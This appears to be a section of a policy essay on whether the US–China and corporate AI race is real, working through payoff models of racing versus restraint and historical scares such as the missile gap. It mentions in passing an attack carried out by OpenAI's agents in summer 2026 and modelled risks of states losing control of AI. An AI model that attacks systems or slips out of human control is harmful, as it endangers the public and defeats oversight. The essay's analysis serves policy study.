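Governments also give up better uses of the same money. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that if Congress refused the extra $350 billion, the department would have to decide how many of its "exquisite weapons and systems" to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The Army is already proposing a similar trade. According to MeriTalk, its request puts more into drones and cuts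 science and technology from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion. Drones may turn out to be the better purchase, but early research would be useful in many more possible futures.

Rushing to prepare can also do harm, even if there is no enemy to race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes how the Pentagon rushed the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests. Hegseth has now told the armed forces to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" between people and AI because he considers the risks of moving too slowly greater.

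Each of the three claims makes a different kind of waste likely. If there is no race, the money is spent on a threat that doesn't exist. If speed doesn't help the winner, rushed testing is harmful even when the rival is real. If talking about a race creates one, the preparation may never look wasteful, because the threat will be real by the time anyone checks.

### Rules given up for a short lead

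Governments can prepare for a race without spending anything, by removing rules. Soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump rescinded an order by President Biden that required basic safety reporting from AI companies. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but did not pass it. The ban's supporters said the United States would lose to China without it.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should win the AI race first and regulate later, because every month gained does more for national security than any oversight could. Abiri argues that this sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules would slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

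Abiri's best evidence suggests that a lead in AI would not last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from rival models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The MMLU scores exaggerate the change, because two models that score near the maximum look equal even if one is much better at harder work. But Raschka's more recent estimate of the gap, made by a different method, also suggests that leads are short.

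The evidence on whether rules slow companies down is more mixed. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites research on environmental regulation that found only small effects on competitiveness. The argument may well hold for incident reports and audits, but it cannot hold for a waiting period or a cap on computing power, which work only by slowing companies down. Supporters of pacing have to concede the delay and argue that it is worthwhile.

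Abiri argues that deregulation threatens security by making cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, letting more people use AI to design biological weapons later, and removing the means of controlling AGI in the long run. A lead in AI offers little protection against these dangers, because a weak safeguard on an American model endangers Americans too. This argument for keeping regulation is weaker when a rule protects nobody, which may be true of some rules that companies complain about. When Google and OpenAI asked Washington to override state AI laws, they objected partly to having to obey many different laws.

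Each country can cite the other as a reason to loosen its AI rules. Abiri finds a milder version of this in China, which in 2023 dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept strict controls on their output. If both governments loosen their rules to keep up, neither gains on the other and both have less oversight.

### What the companies' own words prove

The obvious objection is that the people building AI say they are racing, which makes it hard to insist that nobody is. In July 2026, the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement described intense pressure not to slow down. The next month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report.

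This refutes the claim that there is no race among companies. It calls for some caution, because Arbel and Tokson note that the race gives a lab "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. But many of the signatories were asking for the means to slow down, which would be a strange request if the pressure were only an excuse.

The reply applies much less to governments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, calls the contest between the United States and China largely a fiction and says the real race to AGI is among mainly American companies. Although the pressure felt by an employee in San Francisco is good evidence about OpenAI or Google, it is poor evidence about the Chinese government.

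Grace's claim that speed may not benefit the winner still stands, since she grants from the start that people are racing. The statement gives her claim some support, because the signatories would have had little reason to ask for a way to slow down if going fast were plainly in their interest.

The claim that talk creates the race could also still be true, but the reply cannot confirm it, because the situation in 2026 would look the same whether a race had begun with talk or companies were simply competing for customers. The remedy has changed, however. People might prevent a race by describing the situation more carefully before it begins, but once companies are racing, a chief executive who stopped calling it a race would still have competitors to fear.

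## Whether the incentives force developers and states to race

A chief executive who fears competitors may have to race no matter what they do, or may do better by holding back if they also hold back. A hypothetical example with two sides, which could be companies or countries, shows when each is true. Each side chooses once whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice.

If both hold back, each gets 20 points. If one races alone, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both race, each is equally likely to win 100 or lose 100, so each gets 0 on average.

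| A side's choice | Its points if the rival holds back | Its points if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 20 | −100 |
| Race | 100 | 0 |

If its rival holds back, a side gets 100 by racing and 20 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 0 by racing and −100 by holding back, so racing is better in either case. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides race and get 0, although each would get 20 if both held back.

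### Adding a shared catastrophe

The only danger in the example so far is losing the race. Suppose that racing can also cause a catastrophe, in which each side loses 1,000 points, whoever is to blame, and neither wins the prize. The probability of a catastrophe is *p* if one side races, *q* if both race and zero if both hold back.

| A side's choice | Its average points if the rival holds back | Its average points if the rival races |
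|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 20 | −100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* |
| Race | 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* | −1,000*q* |

If a side expects its rival to hold back, its payoff is now 20 for holding back too and 100 − 1,100*p* for racing. The two are equal when *p* is about 7.3 percent. If *p* is higher, the side does better by holding back.

Against a rival that races, however, holding back gives up any chance of winning, and if a second racer adds no danger, so that *q* equals *p*, it does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. With both probabilities at 10 percent, a side that races against a racer loses 100 points on average, while one that holds back loses 190. Each side should then do whatever it expects the other to do, which makes the game a stag hunt. A side should hold back only if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will, whereas in Katzke and Futerman's example a one-in-nine chance of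 the rival holding back was enough.

A second racer probably does add danger. If each of two projects had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 percent, which is also the point where a side facing a racer no longer gains by joining in. With *p* at 10 percent and *q* above 19 percent, restraint is best whatever the rival does.

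| *p* | *q* | Best answer to restraint | Best answer to racing | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Race (45 beats 20) | Race (−50 beats −145) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | Race (45 beats 20) | Hold back (−145 beats −200) | Chicken: each side wants to be the only racer |
| 10% | 10% | Hold back (20 beats −10) | Race (−100 beats −190) | Stag hunt |
| 10% | 20% | Hold back (20 beats −10) | Hold back (−190 beats −200) | Restraint is always best |

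These thresholds depend on the invented numbers. If racing alone won 200 points instead of 100, a side would need to see a 15 percent risk before it held back when the other side did. If the catastrophe subtracted 10,000 points, a risk of 0.8 percent would be enough.

The size of the danger also matters in two RAND models of the race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon), mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first, according to a summary in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025). *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) concludes that adding to the model risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

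### Why a bigger catastrophe may deter nobody

In the stag hunt above, the threat of a larger catastrophe would not give a side facing a racer a reason to stop. That side risks losing the same 1,000 points whether it races or not, so the size of the loss doesn't affect which choice is better. It would still do better by racing even if the possible loss were a million points.

Tan builds a model on this cancellation. The first side to deploy AGI pays a cost *I* and has a probability π of doing so safely. If it succeeds, the two sides divide a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. If it fails, both lose *D*. On average the two sides get:

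- **Leader:** (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- **Follower:** *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term containing *D* is the same in both lines, so going first beats coming second whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose that deploying subtracts 8 points from a side's payoff and is 80 percent safe, that a catastrophe subtracts 1,000, and that the follower gets none of the prize. A side would rush to deploy for any prize above 10 points, but the prize would have to exceed 260 to justify the risk. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a catastrophe subtracted 2,000 points, the region would stretch from 10 to 510.

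Tan's result depends on comparing going first with coming second. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy anyway, which leaves out the possibility that both sides wait. The model is therefore a good argument that fear alone won't stop a race, but a weak argument against an agreement.

Tan suggests splitting the prize between the leader and the follower, or making developers liable for the harm they cause. As the follower's share approaches one half, the prize needed to justify going first grows without limit. Tan thinks the threat of liability would deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction, because developers can't know in advance how bad a failure would be.

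Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the reward for winning would stay the same. The attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is some evidence against this, because Amodei cited it when he called for a slower pace, and other chief executives soon agreed. But a company gives up much less by calling for a slowdown than by delaying a model.

### How much safety rivals give up

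Developers can also race by being a little less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score (skill minus safety) builds the AI, which works safely with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

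A larger µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners helps less. Unlike selfless researchers, the teams also care who wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

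*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, the team is completely safe. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the advantage of cutting corners stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
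|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because it lets teams judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions because it has little chance of winning safely. When all the teams know each other's skill, the strongest chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If it were more careful, the second team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead is 30 percent safe, while one that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe. This supports Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead, at least if the lead is large.

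Neither pattern holds in every case. Adding teams can slightly reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because a larger group is more likely to include a strong team. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer if all the teams know each other's skill than if each knows only its own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, argue that states may compete less fiercely if they learn that they are far apart in the race, but may take more risks if they learn that they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

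Lower enmity makes every version of the model safer. Tomasik (2013) argues in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* that, in the extreme case where neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, racing would be pointless. A worse catastrophe has the same effect as lower enmity, because losing to a rival is less bad by comparison. In the example with a 1,000-point catastrophe, enmity would be only about 0.18, but five teams that knew each other's skill would still run a risk of about 20 percent when µ is 2.

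### States that choose between racing and pausing

Governments may have to decide whether to allow the development of superintelligence at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race. In the model, a state that pauses is completely safe. A state that races is more likely to beat a pausing rival, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI.

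A state gains 1 point for a safe victory, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. The choice also depends on the size of the gap between them, how much better winning is than losing, and technological uncertainty. When nobody knows exactly what superintelligence requires, having a lead or speeding up is less likely to decide the race.

Suppose that the states are level, the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low. The formulas then give two thresholds for *C*. Above about 1.6, a state should pause as long as its rival does. Above about 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races. In the running example *C* is 4.5, so each state should pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Roussel and colleagues find that greater uncertainty favors pausing. If uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, and both states in the example should pause without having to trust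 each other. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers both thresholds.

A gap between the states can produce a worse result. Suppose the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. Once *C* exceeds about 1.4, the leader should pause regardless of what its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. Between these values, the leader pauses and the weaker state races, which is the outcome that opponents of a unilateral American pause fear.

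Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because people see AI as more dangerous than they used to. They cite a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and President Biden's order on AI safety. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, so concern among voters and researchers does not reliably become policy. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to look carefully at which evidence they chose.

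Rendall and colleagues add war as a risk, alongside losing the race and losing control of AI. Governments in a hurry may let AI make more military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a nuclear launch. Because the two sides' AI strength is hard to compare, both might also enter a crisis expecting to win. Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that a state might attack a rival's AI project.

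The likelihood of such an attack is disputed. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. In the running example, a risk of war would make racing less attractive. It would raise *q* if it came from two hurried armed forces facing each other, and it would also raise *p* if a state that raced alone might provoke an attack.

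Even a state determined to race has reason to help its rival with safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. If both sides in the example are racing, each percentage point cut from *q* saves each side 10 points, no matter which side discovered how to cut it.

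### When rivals can watch and respond

Companies can speed up, slow down and react to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that care only about their own profits and choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

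The result depends on a single measure of how dangerous it is to race, the "effective hazard". Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits rise with its own capability, and β the rate at which they fall with its rival's. For two firms that start level with each other and with safety, there are three possibilities:

- **Hazard below (1 − *g*)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a permanent safe pace.
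- **Hazard between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α:** the firms may settle into either racing or pacing.
- **Hazard above (1 − *g*)α:** pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Better safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. Patience also makes restraint easier. One reason not to postpone an agreement is that once AI is far ahead of safety, the leading firm may race forever, since its existing models would stay dangerous through a long pause.

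In the middle range, each firm can hold the other to a safe pace by threatening to race if the other speeds up. This works less well if firms can hide their progress. A firm that secretly runs at top speed builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can break down when the delay in discovering what a rival has built exceeds a certain length. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay.

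This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use the information to punish a rival that speeds up. Evaluators are therefore more likely to help if companies have already agreed on a pace and can respond when someone exceeds it. Without an agreement, publishing how close the competitors are could make them hurry.

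### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also try to persuade its rival to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) takes its idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't build bombs.

In one model, two states accumulate discoveries until one reaches transformative AI, which benefits that state and harms the other. Neither knows how many discoveries this will take. Research costs money and can cause accidents that hurt both states.

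Under the proposed deal, the lagging state stops its research. Each time the leading state discovers something new, it gives the lagging state an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both abandon it for good. The lagging state gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leading state is sure to reach transformative AI first. Fewer accidents happen too, because only one state is trying out new technology.

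The deal may work only if the leader is ahead by the right amount. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader has to be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the follower has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. If it is three or more ahead, the leader has too little to fear from a race to share anything. They call this the "Goldilocks effect", and it appears when ordinary advances in AI are so useful that even a follower with no hope of catching up would keep doing research. When those advances are worth less, a follower that is far enough behind will accept a deal or drop out.

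A higher cost of losing the race can make the deal easier. When Stafford and Trager cut that cost from 4 to 1 in the same example, no gap made the deal work, because the leader preferred to risk losing.

Sharing technology with the follower may persuade it to stop racing when cash payments would fail. With cash, the gap would widen while the follower did no research, until the leader no longer needed to pay. A follower that foresaw this would start racing again before it fell too far behind, and a leader that expected this response would never start paying. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to remain a threat. Stafford and Trager find that the deal can sometimes survive even if the leader can't detect secret research, because the follower's small chance of winning may not justify the expense and risk of accidents.

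Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons insisted on help with civilian nuclear power in return for agreeing not to build them, and the nuclear powers had reason to accept because several of those countries were close to building a bomb. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The help may also have done some harm, since some studies they cite found that countries receiving it were more likely to pursue weapons. However, one of those studies found that joining the treaty made countries less likely to start a weapons programme.

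The United States and China would have trouble making such a deal now. China is only about three months behind by Raschka's estimate, which may be too close for it to give up, and Trump has refused to share the technology. The deal would also stop only the follower. The leader would be under less pressure to hurry, but it would keep developing transformative AI with no obligation to slow down, and could still lose control of it.

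### When the two sides disagree about the danger

All these models treat a country or company as a single player, but the people who decide for it have interests of their own. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president faces elections every four years and may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. Suppose a leader in the running example counts only half the harm from a catastrophe, because it may come after the leader has left office. If the rival held back, the leader would then race unless *p* was above 13.3 percent, instead of 7.3 percent.

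Most of the models also have only two players. With more players, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to race, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent with two developers and 41 percent with five. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of those could have built a frontier model. Tomasik thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate.

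Disagreement about the risk itself is the hardest omission to repair. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent from a wide range of expert opinion. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. These figures describe different outcomes, but they fall on either side of the 7.3 percent threshold in the running example.

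Suppose one side puts both *p* and *q* at 5 percent, the other puts both at 10 percent, and each knows the other's estimates. The optimistic side would race even if its rival held back, because it expects 45 points from racing alone and only 20 from mutual restraint. The worried side would hold back if its rival did, but it knows its rival will race, so it races too. By their own estimates, the optimistic side loses 50 points on average and the worried side loses 100.

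Both sides would rather have the 20 points from mutual restraint, so both would sign an agreement. But the optimist would break it, since it could gain 25 points by racing alone. To be deterred, it would have to expect a penalty of more than 25 points, which requires the other side to have some way of catching it. Verification therefore matters more when the sides disagree about the danger than when both fear it equally.

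A developer or state that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and expects to win a race may refuse to sign an agreement. If it gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning and puts the probability of catastrophe, *q*, below about 3.8 percent, it prefers a race to mutual restraint. However thorough the inspections, it would sign only if it became less confident of winning or more worried about a catastrophe.

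Two sides can both end up racing even when they estimate the risk to be the same. If both put it at 10 percent, each should hold back only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the other will. If each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other privately puts the risk at 5 percent, that doubt is enough to make both race. They could avoid this by convincing each other of their real estimates, but a side that wanted to race would also have a reason to sound worried.

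Each side may also believe that the danger comes mainly from its rival. Tan calls the resulting incentive to go first the "saviour premium" and calculates it as the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. If a side thinks its own AI would be 90 percent safe and its rival's 80 percent, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 points, the premium is 100 points, as much as the whole prize for racing alone. Both sides can believe that their own AI would be safer, although they can't both be right. The premium also grows with the size of the catastrophe, so a warning about AI can make a side more eager to race if it thinks the warning applies only to its rival.

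## Past races that were prepared for and never occurred

A government deciding how to treat a rival usually has poor evidence of whether the rival is racing, and American governments have several times prepared for a race that the other side had chosen not to enter. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two of these cases as a warning to people who work on AI: the atomic bomb that Germany never built and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1982, is also relevant because it was an attempt to get ahead in AI.

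### The German atomic bomb

In 1939 many physicists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and nobody had good reason to expect Germany to fall behind after that. Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years, joined Albert Einstein in a letter urging President Roosevelt to start an American project. The two men had good evidence that Germany could build a bomb, but much less about whether it was trying to.

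Little happened for two years, until Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941 after British scientists had pressed the Americans to act. Belfield and Christian Ruhl put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of American output in 1944 (*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists).

By then Germany had dropped out. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a full programme. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the work would have taken raw materials and labour from other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, also could not guarantee that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Only the United States made an all-out attempt. According to Belfield, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union made judgments similar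 to Germany's about cost and timing.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, learned from a British colleague in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign. Officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why he was leaving.

Belfield stresses that threat, which suggests that secrecy kept the project going. But one reader of the essay pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information as Rotblat, so ignorance can't be why most of them stayed. They had already worked on the bomb for years, and the United States was still fighting Japan. Belfield agreed that stopping such a project is probably harder than never starting it.

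Szilard tried to limit how the United States used the bomb. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, 70 scientists signed his petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan refused to surrender. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

The Manhattan Project protected nobody from a German bomb, because Germany never built one. It gave the United States a weapon to use against Japan, though people still argue about how much the bombings hastened the surrender. Belfield thinks the project also brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because a government would have struggled to justify such spending in peacetime. Soviet spies then copied the results. Belfield speculates that governments might have found it easier to agree on controls if the bomb had arrived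 after Stalin's death in 1953. Nobody can test that, but the claim that the project brought nuclear weapons forward is fairly strong, since four other powers looked at the same technology during the war and decided that it could wait.

### The missile gap

The missile gap followed a similar mistake about bombers. At a 1955 air display, the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same ten bombers past the reviewing stand more than once, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Western observers counted at least 20 and inferred a fleet of up to 40. American analysts then overestimated Soviet production, and by 1957 the United States had more than 2,500 bombers. The Soviet Union built 93 of the model that caused the most alarm.

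In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American missiles were still failing in tests. U.S. officials feared that a large Soviet missile force could destroy most American bombers on the ground, which would let Moscow attack, or threaten to, without fear of retaliation.

The evidence for such a force was thin. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, explain that Western agencies had no well-placed spies in the Soviet missile programme for most of the 1950s. American U-2 spy planes photographed the test sites but not most of the places where the army might have put finished missiles, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of turning out missiles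 "like sausages". Analysts had little more than a few test flights and rough guesses about what Soviet factories could produce.

They knew how weak this was. In an earlier estimate, reprinted in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they had called their figures for future years "highly tentative". Newspapers were less cautious, and a National Security Agency veteran recalled in the agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981) that the press had credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of working launchers. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John Kennedy blamed Eisenhower's administration for the missile gap.

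The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record each service's 1960 forecasts. The agencies revised their figures in September 1961, in an estimate that appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Forecast | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
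| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The Air Force stood to gain the most money from a large Soviet threat and gave the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. But self-interest cannot fully explain the forecasts, because even the lowest was at least twice the revised figure.

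Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the United States started or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957. The government also funded new research in science and engineering and increased financial aid for college students.

The September estimate concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome for large-scale use, and to develop a smaller missile instead. They had also built 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe. American estimates of these had been roughly right. The Soviet Union therefore had a large missile force, but most of it could not reach the United States.

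American officials learned this mainly from satellites. The first fully successful flight of the secret Corona satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. But analysts could rule out additional missile sites only by checking everywhere they might be, and by September 1961 they had good coverage of just over half of the most likely areas. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, had also told the West that Khrushchev was bluffing.

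Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later wrote that the new estimate had found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones, and Belfield and Ruhl repeat his number. The declassified estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, which allows for sites the satellites had missed. The United States was ahead on either figure.

The American build-up continued anyway. Belfield thinks large ICBM forces arrived about five years earlier because of the scare. These missiles leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

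Correcting the mistake carried risks too. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, let Moscow know in a speech that Washington had seen through the bluff. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days later they tested the largest nuclear bomb in history. Belfield calls the test a response, but they had probably planned it already, since nine days is very little time to prepare such a bomb. Belfield also suggests that the speech helped bring on the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later, which is possible but hard to check.

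It is also doubtful that American fear explains the Soviet build-up of the following years. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in the 1970s that the United States had not instigated the arms race. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes a classified RAND study of the late 1960s that arose from similar doubts about whether each side was simply reacting to the other. The September estimate gives these doubts some support. It dates the Soviet Union's urgent work on a better missile to about 1958 and still predicted that Soviet leaders would want several hundred launchers, which suggests that the threat was real even though its timing had been badly misjudged.

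The scare had one lasting benefit. Political pressure to find out the truth helped produce the reconnaissance satellites, and both superpowers later relied on such intelligence to verify compliance with treaties limiting missiles.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In the early 1980s the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck visited Japan and warned in a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, that Japan was about to take over another American invention. Other computer scientists compared Feigenbaum to Chicken Little. Congress took the warning seriously because Japanese companies had already beaten American ones in cars and consumer electronics. A senior congressional aide said they were "invading our microelectronics industry".

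Several governments and companies responded. *Project START* names three new programmes, ESPRIT in Europe, Alvey in Britain and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in the United States. By 1985 MCC, a research consortium of American companies, had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). Congress helped by cutting the antitrust liability of such joint ventures to a third of its normal level. Fear of a foreign rival thus led Congress to give competitors some of the legal protection that Amodei now wants for talks about safety.

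The largest American response came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage naval battles. DARPA eventually spent $1.0 billion over ten years.

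Japan spent much less, 54.15 billion yen or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa (1993) in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. One American programme therefore cost about 2.4 times as much as the Japanese project it responded to. Not all of that spending can be attributed to the scare, because DARPA's computer scientists already wanted such a programme and President Reagan was already raising defence spending.

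Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, did not share the fear. They went to Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used the threat in private conversations with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman. He also said he had made the trip to gather material for this argument. The executive summary of DARPA's plan doesn't mention Japan.

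The troubles of Japan's Fifth Generation project were public knowledge by 1992. That June, the New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", in an article Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The project had missed many of its goals, the computer industry had moved in a different direction, and the government was giving the software away to anyone who wanted it, including foreigners.

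Expert reviewers were kinder to the project. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* credits it with raising Japan's scientific prestige and sending engineers back to their companies with research experience. It also criticises the organisers for fixing phases and milestones in advance, as if ten years of basic research were an industrial development project. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) put the project's economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", but thought this was the wrong way to judge basic research and that the impact might one day be enormous.

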